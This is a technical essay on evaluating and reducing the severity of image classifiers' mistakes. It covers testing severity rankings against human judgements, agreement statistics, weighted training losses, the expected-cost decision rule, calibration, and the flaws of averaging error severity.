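A full description can contain several errors of different kinds. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compares nine models' descriptions of 200 pictures with the best human description of each. The models date from 2017 to 2025. The score for similarity in meaning averaged 0.71 when the model made no errors, 0.38 when it invented an object, about 0.41 when it overlooked or misidentified one, and 0.47 when it recognised an important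 object but did not mention it.

This ranks errors by lost similarity, not by how bad people find them. Writing "woman" instead of "man" changes a single word, yet people in the Chinese study described earlier judged gender errors to be the worst type. The averages also combine the effects of errors that occur together. For example, a 2017 model described people fleeing a fire as "a group of people sitting in front of a building", which is wrong in more than one way. The newest models made almost none of these errors on the 200 pictures, so grading their errors would require harder pictures.

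*Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) grades hallucinations, which are details in a description that the picture does not support. A minor error scores 1, a moderate one 2 and a major one 3, and a description's severity is the average over its errors. Oddly, adding two minor errors to a description with one major error lowers its severity from 3 to 1.67. Using the sum or the worst error's score would avoid this, but only people's ratings could show which of the three measures comes closest to their overall judgement.

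Alqahtani and colleagues used the scores to train a model on pairs of descriptions, one better than the other. For each pair, training reduces the loss

−log σ(0.1 · (Δ − 0.5 · S/3))

where Δ is how much the model's preference for the better description has grown since training began, S is the severity of the worse description, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A higher S means that Δ must be larger to reach the same loss. But the effect is tiny with these settings. For the same Δ, a pair with S = 3 pulls on the model's weights at most about 3% harder than a pair with S = 1.

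Unsurprisingly, the results were mixed. On one benchmark, a measure of invented objects fell from 53.0 to 36.0 with severity scores and to 37.7 with ordinary training on pairs. With a second version that used severity scores, it fell only to 40.3. On another benchmark, ordinary training did slightly better than both versions with severity scores. The versions used different training pairs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of severity. Alqahtani and colleagues had no independent human audit of their data, and they describe severity as an annotation scale, not a calibrated measure of real-world risk.

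## Testing the ranking against human preferences

A builder can test a severity matrix by showing people some errors and comparing their judgements with the matrix's predictions. These should be different people from those whose ratings were used to build the matrix, because a model fitted to one group's ratings also fits that group's quirks. Even the order of whole types of error can change from one group to the next, as *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* found when it failed to reproduce an earlier ranking. If the builder has predicted scores for unrated errors, the test should include some of those errors too.

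### Collecting the choices

Asking people which of two errors is worse tests the ranking better than asking them to rate each error, because people don't have to decide what each score means. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, had eight people judge how well captions matched images. On average, they were faster and agreed more when they compared two captioned images than when they rated one at a time. The study was small and did not involve classifier errors, but older research on comparative judgement also suggests that comparing works better than rating.

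A question could show two pictures and read: "A program labelled this truck 'cat' and this frog 'ship'. Which mistake is worse?" If the matrix is meant to predict surprise or harm, "worse" should be replaced with "more surprising" or "more harmful". For the main result, the pairs should be a random sample of the classifier's actual errors.

The first step should be to remove images whose official label is wrong. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) showed each apparent error of several classifiers to five crowd workers and asked whether the predicted class was relevant to the image. Counting a prediction as correct if at least four workers accepted it drastically reduced the error rates.

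Seeing the classifier's answer can also sway people. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), participants saw sentences that were impossible to classify, with an invented classifier's predictions. They agreed with the predictions 67% of the time, although only 20% of the predictions were correct. The same could happen with blurred pictures, making an error look milder than it is. Asking people to name the object before they see the label should help.

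Ratings also depend on the mix of items in the survey. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) showed 165 people the output of a program that reads handwritten digits, with errors in 3%, 30% or 60% of the items. People who saw more errors gave lower ratings for correctness and reasonableness. An average rating from a survey containing only errors is therefore hard to compare with one from a survey where errors are rare. Choices between two errors are less affected, because both errors appear in the same survey.

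### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is pairwise agreement, the share of choices in which the model gives a higher severity to the error that the person called worse. If the model gives both errors the same severity, the choice counts as half a match, which is the average score for a random guess. A model that gives every error the same severity therefore scores 50%.

If the new people gave ratings, the builder can compare the model's order with the order of their average ratings. Two measures are common, and both run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Kendall's correlation looks at every pair of errors and counts the pairs that the model and people put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D). The usual version for data with ties is

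τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_m) × (C + D + T_p))

where T_m is the number of pairs tied only in the model's scores and T_p the number tied only in people's ratings. Spearman's correlation replaces the scores with ranks and then calculates the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. Tied errors share the average of the ranks they would have occupied.

In this invented example, a crude model gives one score to every confusion between vehicles and another to every confusion of a vehicle with an animal.

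| Truck labelled | Model's severity | People's average | Model's rank | People's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Ship | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Cat | 4 | 7 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Frog | 4 | 8 | 3.5 | 4 |

Four of the six pairs are in the same order and the other two are tied in the model's scores. Kendall's correlation is 4/√(6 × 4), or 0.82. Spearman's is 0.89, and pairwise agreement is 5/6, or 83%. These measures give different values for the same data, so it would be a mistake to compare one study's Spearman correlation with another's Kendall correlation. For example, one of Minni and colleagues' models had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with human ratings and a Kendall correlation of 0.81.

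The crude model does well here even though it gives cat and frog the same score. Label hierarchies produce many such ties, so it helps to report the share of tied pairs alongside the correlation.

Agreement rates on yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this error egregious?", need a correction for chance. If two raters each answer "yes" at random 5% of the time, they will still agree on 90.5% of the errors. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by dividing the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracting the result from 1, so it is 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), people who checked a model's answers to questions about images agreed 98.3% of the time, but alpha was 0.86, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 88%.

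### The human ceiling

No model can match every choice, because people disagree with one another. To find the human ceiling, the builder gives the same pairs of errors to several people and calculates how often two of them make the same choice.

Suppose a model matches 150 of 200 choices (an invented example). That is 75%, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If two people match each other 84% of the time, the model covers

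(75 − 50) / (84 − 50) = 25/34

or about 74% of the distance from chance to the ceiling. The margin of error stretches this figure from about 56% to 91%, even if the ceiling is exactly right. It would be wider still if the 200 choices came from ten people who all judged the same 20 pairs, because those choices are not independent.

A model may also be able to exceed 84%. If 90% of people think error A is worse than error B, two random people will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always picks A will match 90% of people. When two people agree 84% of the time on average, the best possible model would match between 84% and 91% of individual choices, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. If the limit is 91%, the model in the example covers only 61% of the distance. A builder with many answers per pair can calculate the true limit by averaging the majority's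 share of the answers over all pairs.

For ratings, the equivalent is split-half reliability. The builder divides the raters into two random halves, averages each half's ratings for every error, and correlates the two sets of averages. Averaging the correlations from many random splits gives a stable estimate, r. Because each half has only half the raters, r understates the reliability of the full group's averages, which is about 2r/(1 + r). If r is 0.60, the reliability is 0.75. A model that predicted the true averages exactly would then correlate at about √0.75, or 0.87, with the measured ones.

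A model's correlation with human rankings is hard to interpret unless we also know how well the human rankings correlate with one another. *IRR* (2024) tested how well vision-language models rank written reviews of images. In English, the correlations between the models' rankings and the human rankings were between 0.3 and 0.6. *IRR* also measured how well the human rankings correlated with one another, which showed that the models had room to improve.

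The new model should also be compared with a baseline. A constant score gets 50%, which almost any model can beat, so a free alternative such as distance in WordNet is a better baseline. Suppose WordNet matches 140 of the same 200 choices. Both models are right on 125, only the new model is right on 25, and only WordNet is right on 15. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would occur by chance about 15% of the time. To justify paying for the new model, the builder would need more choices, ideally for pairs that the two models order differently.

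Another useful check is whether people agree with the model more often when its scores are further apart. *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (2026) did this for automatic scores of edited pictures, using 970 choices by 19 people. On one task, people's choices matched one of the scores 68.7% of the time overall. Agreement was 48.5%, no better than chance, when the two pictures had nearly equal scores, and 81.8% for the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps. A severity model with this pattern would be useful for separating mild errors from bad ones, but small differences between its scores would mean little.

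### Testing the worst errors separately

A model can score well on average and still fail completely on the egregious errors, because there are so few of them. Suppose 5% of a classifier's errors are egregious. In 200 random pairs, about 20 will include an egregious error, and probably none will include two. A model that rates every egregious error as mild could get all 20 wrong and still score 75%, the same as in the example above, by matching the human choice in 150 (83%) of the other 180 pairs.

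Averages cause a similar problem when researchers use severity to compare classifiers. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) examined two methods that train classifiers to respect a label hierarchy. As the researchers increased the hierarchy's influence, average severity fell, but mainly because the classifiers made many more mild errors. They did as badly as an ordinary classifier on severe errors. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) found that several methods had a lower average severity than its own on a large set of ImageNet pictures but made far more mistakes at every level of severity.

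To test the severe end of the ranking, the builder can ask people which errors they find egregious and report two figures. The first is the share of these errors that the model places above its cut-off, which is low when the model misses many of them. The second is the share of errors above the cut-off that people find egregious, which is low when the model raises many false alarms.

The sample has to include errors that the model rates as mild, since any egregious errors it has missed will be among them. To save money, a study could have people judge every error above the cut-off but only a random tenth of those below it. Each egregious error found in that tenth then counts as ten missed ones.

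The figures will still be uncertain. If people find 30 egregious errors in a random sample and the model has caught all of them, the true share of misses could be as high as about 10%, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of egregious errors in the sample. People's choices between two egregious errors can test how the model orders them, but these comparisons need their own ceiling, because people are likely to agree less often when two errors are close in severity.

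### The human study by Olmo and colleagues

Olmo and colleagues asked experienced Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to rate how reasonable their finished classifiers' errors were, using the same 0-to-4 scale as in the class-level survey. The survey covered 50 errors on ImageNet and 60 on CIFAR-10+, a set of new pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes, on which all their classifiers did much worse. For the small CIFAR-type pictures, workers could also say that they couldn't make sense of the image.

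On ImageNet, the average rating was 1.456 for the ordinary classifier and 2.897 for one retrained with the WordNet matrix. On the CIFAR-type pictures, the ordinary classifier averaged 0.741 and the three retrained ones averaged between 1.725 and 1.799. These retrained averages are still below the midpoint of 2, on the unreasonable side of the scale.

Olmo and colleagues do not report the number of raters or the spread of the ratings. If the average ratings of individual errors had a spread of about one point, the gap between the ordinary classifier and the retrained ones would be at least five standard errors, which is too large to be chance. The small gaps among the retrained classifiers could be chance.

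The way they selected the errors makes the size of the improvement hard to interpret. They chose pictures at random from those that every classifier got wrong, and kept only errors that were more than a certain distance from the true class. This compares all the classifiers on the same hard pictures, but it leaves out every picture that only some of them got wrong, so the test can't be used to tell whether retraining added new errors. Pictures that every classifier gets wrong are also more likely to have a wrong official label, in which case raters may be judging a correct answer.

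The distance threshold could make one classifier look better than another that is equally good. Suppose that on each picture, two classifiers each have an even and independent chance of making an error that people rate 1 or an error that they rate 3, so both average 2. If a researcher keeps only the pictures where the first classifier's error is rated 1, the first classifier will average 1 and the second will still average 2. Olmo and colleagues do not give the threshold, and their description doesn't make clear whether one classifier's error or every classifier's error had to exceed it. If the rule applied equally to every classifier, it would not favour any of them in this way.

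The study also mainly tests the retrained classifiers rather than the rankings. The similarity matrix affects people's ratings only indirectly, through the errors a classifier makes after retraining, so even a rough matrix could do well. The three retrained classifiers had almost the same average rating although their matrices came from very different sources, which suggests that broad distinctions, such as animals against vehicles, may have affected the ratings more than finer ones did.

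Olmo and colleagues could have measured how much the content of the matrix mattered by training a classifier with a shuffled matrix, as Bertinetto and colleagues did with a shuffled tree. They could also have tested the matrices directly, using data they already had, by correlating each error's entry with its average rating. The threshold would have made this harder, because errors far from the true class have similar entries.

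Better ratings also don't prove that people would prefer the retrained classifier as a product. *More Than Accuracy* (2020) reports interviews in which people found plausible errors more tolerable than seemingly random ones, but it leaves open whether systems that make plausible errors are preferable. It points out that an absurd error, such as a cat labelled "airplane", could usefully alert people that a system is not trustworthy.

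### The hard and soft scores

Olmo and colleagues also used two automatic scores to compare the classifiers. They averaged their three similarity matrices, which came from human confusions, direct ratings and WordNet. For each picture that every classifier got wrong, they looked up the similarity between the true class and each classifier's answer in the averaged matrix. The soft score divides one point equally among the classifiers with the highest similarity. The hard score, judging by the reported totals, gives a point only when there is no tie for the highest similarity.

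These scores are circular. Three of the four classifiers were trained to favour confusions between classes that one of the matrices rates as similar, and were then scored with the average of the same matrices. The problem is worse for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where WordNet was the only matrix built for the full list of classes, so the WordNet-trained classifier was presumably scored with the same matrix used to train it. A high score is evidence that the training worked as intended, but not that the matrix matches people's judgements.

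On the CIFAR-type pictures, the scores conflicted with people's preferences. The table also gives the classifiers' losses under each of the three matrices. Lower losses are better, and higher values are better in the other columns.

| Classifier | Human rating | Hard score | Soft score | Loss, confusions | Loss, ratings | Loss, WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on confusions | 1.799 | 703 | 2,353 | 2.29 | 2.13 | 2.31 |
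| Trained on WordNet | 1.743 | 1,091 | 2,783 | 2.41 | 2.02 | 2.46 |
| Trained on ratings | 1.725 | 876 | 2,674 | 2.99 | 2.06 | 3.09 |
| Ordinary | 0.741 | 780 | 2,505 | 8.25 | 4.60 | 8.71 |

The classifier trained on confusions has the best human rating but the worst hard and soft scores. Across the four classifiers, each score has a Kendall correlation of 0 and a Spearman correlation of −0.2 with the human ratings. Four classifiers are too few for a precise correlation, and three of the ratings are nearly equal. But people rated the ordinary classifier's errors less than half as reasonable as those of the classifier trained on confusions, even though the ordinary classifier did better on both automatic scores. This mismatch may arise partly because people saw only far-off errors, while the scores covered all the shared errors.

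Olmo and colleagues also argue that loss is a poor measure of explicability. When each retrained classifier is measured with its own loss, the one trained on ratings has the lowest loss (2.06, against 2.29 and 2.46), yet people gave its errors the lowest rating of the three. However, these values come from three different loss functions, so they aren't directly comparable. Within a single column of the table, where the loss function is the same, the losses match people's ratings much better. The losses based on confusions and on WordNet both put the four classifiers in the same order as people did, and all three losses put the ordinary classifier last.

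So on these pictures, the losses matched people's ratings better than did the scores that Olmo and colleagues designed to replace them. The order may match exactly only by chance, because the top three ratings are so close. Loss also depends on how often the classifier is right and how confident it is, so it doesn't measure severity alone.

On ImageNet, the hard and soft scores ranked the two classifiers in the same order as people did, but they suggest that the 50 rated errors were unusual. The hard scores were 151 for the ordinary classifier and 183 for the retrained one, and the soft scores were 846 and 878. These totals imply 1,724 shared errors, of which 1,390 (81%) were ties. In most ties, both classifiers presumably gave the same wrong label, which people would rate the same.

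If so, the two classifiers would have given different answers on only about ten of 50 randomly chosen shared errors. The ratings of those ten would have had to rise by about seven points each to raise the overall average by 1.44 points, which is impossible on a scale that spans only four. The sample must therefore have contained far more disagreements between the classifiers than shared errors usually do. The doubled rating is good evidence that retraining can replace some absurd errors with reasonable ones, but a typical shared error probably improved much less.

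### Later studies

Few researchers since 2020 have tried to check a severity ranking of class labels against people's judgements, and no one seems to have carried out the full test described here. The closest earlier example is from 2014, when Christie and colleagues compared predicted annoyance with people's ratings for classes left out of the training data. For ImageNet, Peychev and colleagues compared their program with an expert panel, but mainly on the type of error.

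Most newer research treats the label hierarchy as the correct answer. Sani and Anand (2025) propose a score in *Hier-COS* for how closely a classifier's ranking of all classes by probability follows the order in the hierarchy. On a set of species photographs, their classifier scored 0.96 and an ordinary one scored 0.46, although the two were almost equally accurate (71.15% and 70.86%). Their classifier clearly learned the hierarchy, but the score doesn't measure whether people would find its answers more sensible.

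The same gap exists for vision-language models. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du et al., 2025) places a model's free-text answer in a tree and gives partial credit for the part of the path it shares with the correct label. For instance, "a mode of transport" is true of a picture of a train but not specific enough, so it scores 1.00 for precision and 0.75 for recall.

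The researchers placed 416 answers in the tree by hand to check their programs' placements against human judgement. The best program chose exactly the same place for 47.1% of them. This comparison tests the step before the severity score, not the score itself. They suggest that experts could assign weights to the tree's edges to correct for unevenly detailed branches.

Some indirect evidence suggests that counting steps in a tree may be a poor guide to human judgement. In *Misalignment of Semantic Relation Knowledge between WordNet and Human Intuition*, Cao, Teufel and colleagues (2024) asked 48 crowd workers to complete sentences such as "a [word] is a kind of a ...". If people thought in WordNet's steps, they should have named nearby categories much more often than distant ones. But the Spearman correlation between the number of steps and how often people gave an answer was only −0.09 for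 broader categories and −0.18 for narrower ones.

This result doesn't apply directly to classifier errors, because it concerns a word and the categories above or below it, whereas an error usually involves two classes on different branches of the tree. People also named only categories that came to mind, so the result leaves out the very distant pairs for which a tree is probably most reliable.

den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, did test a use of hierarchies on people. Their classifier returns a set of possible labels that is likely to contain the right one, and can replace several similar labels with a general category. In a preliminary user study, these sets matched people's preferences better than ordinary sets did. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a tree's categories in answers, but it does not show that distances in the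 tree predict how bad an error seems.

Researchers in neighbouring fields test their scores against people more often. *Fully Authentic Visual Question Answering Dataset from Online Communities* (2023) compared six automatic scores using 1,200 judgements by ten subject experts of models' answers to questions about images. A test of a severity matrix could be equally modest. If ten people each judged 400 pairs of errors, they would make 4,000 choices. These would cost about $110 in total if each choice cost as much as one of Olmo and colleagues' ratings, adjusted for the higher pay in 2025.

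## Using the ranking in training, decisions and scoring

Developers can use a severity ranking to train a classifier, choose which label it should return, and compare finished classifiers. Most of these uses need more than the right order of errors.

| Use | What the ranking has to get right |
|---|---|
| Weighted training loss | The relative sizes of the similarities in each row, including the one for the correct label |
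| Expected-cost rule and average severity | The relative sizes of the severities, on one scale for all true classes, with zero for a correct label |
| HOPS, a score for how a classifier ranks all its classes | The order of the errors within each row |

### A loss with similarity weights

For a picture of a truck, ordinary cross-entropy loss is −log p(truck), where p is the classifier's probability. Olmo and colleagues add a term for every other class, weighted by its similarity to the true class:

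L = −Σⱼ W(c, j) · log p(j)

Here c is the true class and W(c, j) is the entry for c and j in the similarity matrix. Suppose there are three classes, and the row for trucks has weights of 1 for truck, 0.5 for car and 0.05 for frog. The loss for a truck is then

L = −log p(truck) − 0.5 · log p(car) − 0.05 · log p(frog)

To find where this loss is lowest, divide the weights by their total, 1.55. This gives shares q of 0.645, 0.323 and 0.032. The loss is 1.55 times

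−Σⱼ q(j) · log p(j) = −Σⱼ q(j) · log q(j) + Σⱼ q(j) · log(q(j)/p(j))

The first sum on the right doesn't depend on the classifier. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the classifier gives truck 64.5%, car 32.3% and frog 3.2%, even if the picture clearly shows a truck.

So the weighted loss is a way of training on soft labels, targets that spread probability over several classes. Doubling a whole row doesn't change its target, but makes pictures of that class count twice as much in training.

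This loss can be lower for a wrong answer than for a right one. A classifier that gives truck 98%, car 1.9% and frog 0.1% has a loss of 2.35. One that gives truck 30%, car 60% and frog 10% gets the label wrong but has a loss of 1.57. A classifier that matched the target exactly would still answer "truck", but with a smaller lead over "car" than after ordinary training. An unusual picture could therefore more easily cause an error.

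The correct label's weight determines the size of that lead. Raters score only wrong labels, so the builder has to choose this weight. Increasing it from 1 to 4 in the example raises the target for truck from 64.5% to 88%.

Having many classes also lowers the target for the correct label, because path similarity in WordNet never reaches zero and the small weights on wrong labels add up. If the wrong labels in a list of 1,000 had an average similarity of 0.08, the target for the correct label would be 1/(1 + 999 × 0.08), or about 1.2%. Setting the lowest similarities to zero would avoid this.

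### Two lemmas about the loss

Olmo and colleagues prove two lemmas to show that their loss discourages egregious errors. The first is that when a classifier gives one wrong class a high probability and another a low one, the loss is lower if the more explicable class has the high probability. This is correct, and it requires only that the weights within a row be in the right order. In the example, swapping the probabilities of car and frog in the wrong answer raises the loss from 1.57 to 2.38.

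The second lemma is about moving some probability ε from class a to class b. If p(a) is the probability of a after the move and p(b) is the probability of b before it, the loss changes by

W(c, a) · log((p(a) + ε)/p(a)) − W(c, b) · log((p(b) + ε)/p(b))

Suppose frog rises from 50% to 60% while car falls from 20% to 10%. The loss goes up if car's weight is more than 0.26 times frog's. Olmo and colleagues invert the ratio of logarithms in their lemma's condition, so it would require car's weight to be at least 3.8 times frog's. The loss therefore discourages this shift in more cases than the lemma implies.

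However, the loss does not discourage every increase in the probability of an egregious class. If frog rises from 0.1% to 1.1% while car falls from 50% to 49%, the loss goes down, because frog was below its target of 3.2%. The lemmas concern only which of two wrong classes should have more probability, not accuracy. Olmo and colleagues also simulated a case with two highly explicable wrong classes, and concluded that ordinary cross-entropy does more to favour the correct class when no error would surprise anyone.

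### What the weights cost in accuracy

On CIFAR-10 and related pictures, all three weighted classifiers were less accurate than the ordinary one:

| Trained with | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10+ | ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 91.85% | 48.80% | 65.20% |
| Direct ratings | 91.17% | 47.50% | 63.70% |
| WordNet | 86.03% | 44.90% | 56.71% |
| Human confusions | 83.61% | 43.23% | 55.50% |

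Direct ratings gave the best trade-off, because people rated the errors of all three retrained classifiers about equally reasonable and direct ratings added the fewest errors. The ordinary classifier made 815 errors per 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Direct ratings added 68, WordNet added 582, and human confusions doubled the ordinary classifier's total. Olmo and colleagues describe the accuracy of their classifiers as comparable to the ordinary one's, which is fair only for direct ratings.

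The difference may come from how much weight each matrix gave to wrong classes. An ordinary classifier gives these classes very low probabilities, so its weighted loss is high if the matrix weights them heavily. On CIFAR-10, that loss was 5.04 with direct ratings, 14.76 with confusions and 16.04 with WordNet.

The classifier trained on confusions may have ended up with almost even probabilities. Its own loss was 2.25, close to the 2.30 (ln 10) it would get by giving every class 10%, if the weights in each row add up to 1. This is odd because people nearly always labelled the pictures correctly, so a matrix of their raw confusion rates should have most of its weight on the diagonal. It is therefore worth printing a row's target before training on it.

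For the larger datasets, Olmo and colleagues fine-tuned existing classifiers with WordNet weights. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 70.48% to 70.63%, a difference of 15 pictures in 10,000, which could easily be chance. Accuracy fell from 11.70% to 11.54% on CIFAR-100+, a harder set of new pictures, and from 79.68% to 78.74% on ImageNet.

These small changes may mean that fine-tuning left most of the classifier's behaviour as it was. On the CIFAR-100 pictures that both the original and fine-tuned classifiers got wrong, they gave the same wrong label 69.2% of the time. By WordNet's measure, the fine-tuned classifier's label was closer to the truth for 18.3% of these pictures, and the original's was closer for 12.6%.

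### Other training methods

Bertinetto and colleagues calculate soft labels directly from a label hierarchy. The target for class A when the true class is C is proportional to

exp(−β · d(A, C))

where d is the height of their lowest common ancestor (LCA) divided by the height of the whole tree, and β controls how quickly the target falls with distance. With β = 4, a class at the greatest possible distance gets 1.8% as much as the correct one. This looks negligible, but 500 such classes would together get nine times as much as the correct one.

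In results collected by Sani and Anand, two values of β that put the errors in the same order gave very different accuracies. On tieredImageNet-H, a set of 608 ImageNet classes, soft labels reached 69.3% accuracy with β = 30 but only 17.3% with β = 4. An ordinary classifier reached 73.6%.

Bertinetto and colleagues' other method, hierarchical cross-entropy, keeps all of the target on the correct class. It splits the classifier's probability for that class into one probability for each step down the tree, such as the probability of "vehicle" and then the probability of "truck" given "vehicle". The loss is a weighted sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, with more weight on steps near the top.

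The first section described two classifiers with the same cross-entropy loss on a picture of a truck, although one gave most of its probability to car and the other to frog. If the lower step counts half as much as the upper one, the hierarchical loss is 0.86 for the classifier that answered car and 1.41 for the one that answered frog. A confident correct answer still has a loss near zero, so this method avoids the main drawback of soft labels.

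Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026), in *When Labels Have Structure*, split the training target between the true class and the broader categories above it in the tree. Their loss gave higher accuracy than ordinary cross-entropy in 15 of 18 combinations of network and dataset, with an average gain of 4.66 points. However, each accuracy figure is the best of six runs for their method and the best of four for cross-entropy.

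They did not measure severity separately from accuracy. On aircraft photographs, their classifier did at least as well as the ordinary one on 59 of 70 aircraft families, but it also named the exact aircraft more often, 80.6% of the time against 69.9%. The improvement on families could therefore come from fewer errors rather than milder ones.

*H²EDL* (Liu and Zhuang, 2026) trains a classifier to make a separate decision at each branch of the tree. The classifier also estimates how much evidence supports each decision, so it can give high confidence that an aircraft is a Boeing but low confidence about which model it is. The aircraft comparison in the first section is better evidence that this method makes errors milder, because it and ordinary training were about equally accurate there.

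Some methods need no training. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* rewrites the class descriptions that CLIP compares with each picture. The method prompts a language model to explain how each class differs from its neighbours in the tree, such as a cleaver from a letter opener, and to write descriptions that mention the broader category, such as "a type of knife".

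These descriptions helped mainly by reducing the number of errors. Averaged over five datasets, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 78.5%, while the average severity of the errors fell only from 2.48 to 2.43.

Among these researchers, only Olmo and colleagues seem to have asked people to rate the errors of their finished classifiers.

### Choosing the label with the lowest expected cost

The expected-cost rule uses the severity matrix after training. For each possible answer k, it adds up the severity of that answer under every possible true class, weighted by the classifier's probabilities:

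expected cost of k = Σⱼ p(j) · M(j, k)

where M(j, k) is the severity of labelling class j as class k. The rule then chooses the answer with the lowest total.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture probabilities of 0.40 for car, 0.35 for cat and 0.25 for dog. The penalty for confusing a cat with a dog is 1. The penalty for confusing a car with either animal is 4 in one version of the example and 1.2 in another.

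| Answer | Expected cost if car–animal errors cost 4 | Expected cost if they cost 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.60 × 4 = 2.40 | 0.60 × 1.2 = 0.72 |
| Cat | 0.40 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.85 | 0.40 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.73 |
| Dog | 0.40 × 4 + 0.35 × 1 = 1.95 | 0.40 × 1.2 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.83 |

With a penalty of 4, the rule picks "cat", although "car" is the most probable label, because the picture probably shows an animal and naming the wrong animal is a mild error. With a penalty of 1.2, it picks "car". The switch happens at 1.25. The order of the errors is the same with both penalties, so order alone can't determine which label the rule picks.

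The gap between a correct answer and the mildest error also matters. Adding the same number to the penalty for every error, while leaving correct answers at zero, makes the differences between errors smaller relative to the gap between an error and a correct answer. In the first version of the example, adding more than 11 to each error changes the answer from "cat" to "car". The builder can't measure this gap from choices between two errors, and so has to estimate it separately.

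In *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, Karthik and colleagues applied the rule to ordinary classifiers, with LCA height as the penalty for an error. They proved that the rule always chooses a label i if its probability p(i) is above 0.5. Let h be the height of the LCA of i and another label j. If the true class is outside the smallest category containing both labels, either answer gets the same penalty. Classes within that category add at least h · p(i) to the expected penalty for answering j, but at most h · (1 − p(i)), which is less, to the expected penalty for answering i.

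The same result holds for any symmetric penalties that obey the triangle inequality, such as distances in a psychological embedding. It does not hold for asymmetric penalties such as the snake contest's, under which the best prediction can be a venomous species with a probability of only 30%.

Modern classifiers often give their first choice a probability above 0.5, so the rule seldom changes the answer when the costs come from a tree. Karthik and colleagues found that it reduced severity only marginally. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* tested the rule on CLIP with ImageNet pictures. The average severity of the errors fell from 5.46 to 5.39, and accuracy fell from 76.58% to 76.46%.

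The rule affects the classifier's other guesses much more than its first. Ranking all the classes by expected cost moves classes related to the first choice up the list, and Karthik and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the average distance between the true class and the top guesses. This could help in an app that suggests five species for the user to choose from.

They also tested the rule with a shuffled hierarchy, made by randomly reassigning the classes to the tips of the tree. The rule's lists of guesses still scored much better on the shuffled tree than those from methods trained on that tree. The rule also kept almost all of its accuracy, because it left confident answers unchanged, while the methods trained on the shuffled tree made more errors.

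This makes the rule a fairly safe way to try out an uncertain ranking, but it also shows that even a meaningless matrix can produce a good score when the same matrix is used to evaluate the results.

### Whether the probabilities are accurate

The expected-cost rule also needs accurate probabilities. If the classifier in the example had given "car" a probability of 0.60 when it should have given 0.40, the rule would have kept "car". Expected calibration error measures this problem as the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. It is zero if the two match at every confidence level, so that the classifier is right on 70% of the pictures where its confidence is 70%, for example.

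Karthik and colleagues found an error of 1.6% for an ordinary classifier on tieredImageNet-H and 57.2% for one trained on soft labels with β = 4. The second figure is high partly because soft labels are meant to make the classifier give even a clear picture of a truck only a modest probability of "truck". Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a number chosen using separate pictures and then calculates the probabilities, reduced the 57.2% error to 11.1%.

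Ordinary classifiers can also be badly calibrated. On aircraft photographs, Liu and Zhuang measured a calibration error of 19.5% for an ordinary classifier and 8.8% for their hierarchical one. On skin lesions, the figures were 31.4% and 16.4%. Doubling the training time on the aircraft photographs raised the ordinary classifier's calibration error to 24.1% without improving its accuracy. A builder should therefore check calibration on the product's own pictures before using the rule.

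Combining a weighted training loss with the expected-cost rule can count the same ranking twice. The loss in the earlier example trains a classifier to give "truck" 64.5% and "car" 32.3% for a picture that is certainly a truck. If calling a car "truck" were rated more than twice as severe as the reverse, the rule would answer "car" for that picture. Using the rule with an ordinary classifier is simpler and lets the builder change the severity matrix without retraining.

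### Averaging the severity of errors

Mean mistake severity averages over errors only, so extra mild errors can improve it. Suppose a classifier makes ten errors of severity 3, for an average of 3.0. If it then makes ten more errors of severity 1, the average falls to 2.0, although the classifier has got worse. Any extra error milder than the current average has this effect.

Sani and Anand collected results on iNaturalist-19, a set of species photographs. A classifier by Barz and Denzler had the lowest mean mistake severity (1.99) of all the classifiers built on the same type of network, but it was right only 37.4% of the time. An ordinary classifier had a mean mistake severity of 2.23 and was right 70.9% of the time.

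The same flaw can hide progress. Bertinetto and colleagues compared well-known ImageNet classifiers from different years and found that newer ones made far fewer errors, but the distribution of error severity had hardly changed. If that distribution stays the same while the total number of errors halves, the number of egregious errors also halves, and users will notice the improvement.

Mean mistake severity compares two classifiers fairly when they make the same number of errors. In *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025), two classifiers of diatoms (microscopic algae) each made 67 errors on 219 pictures. The average severity was 1.21 for the classifier trained on several taxonomic levels and 1.96 for the one trained only on species. The first classifier's errors were milder, since it named the right genus in 62 of them, compared with 45 for the second.

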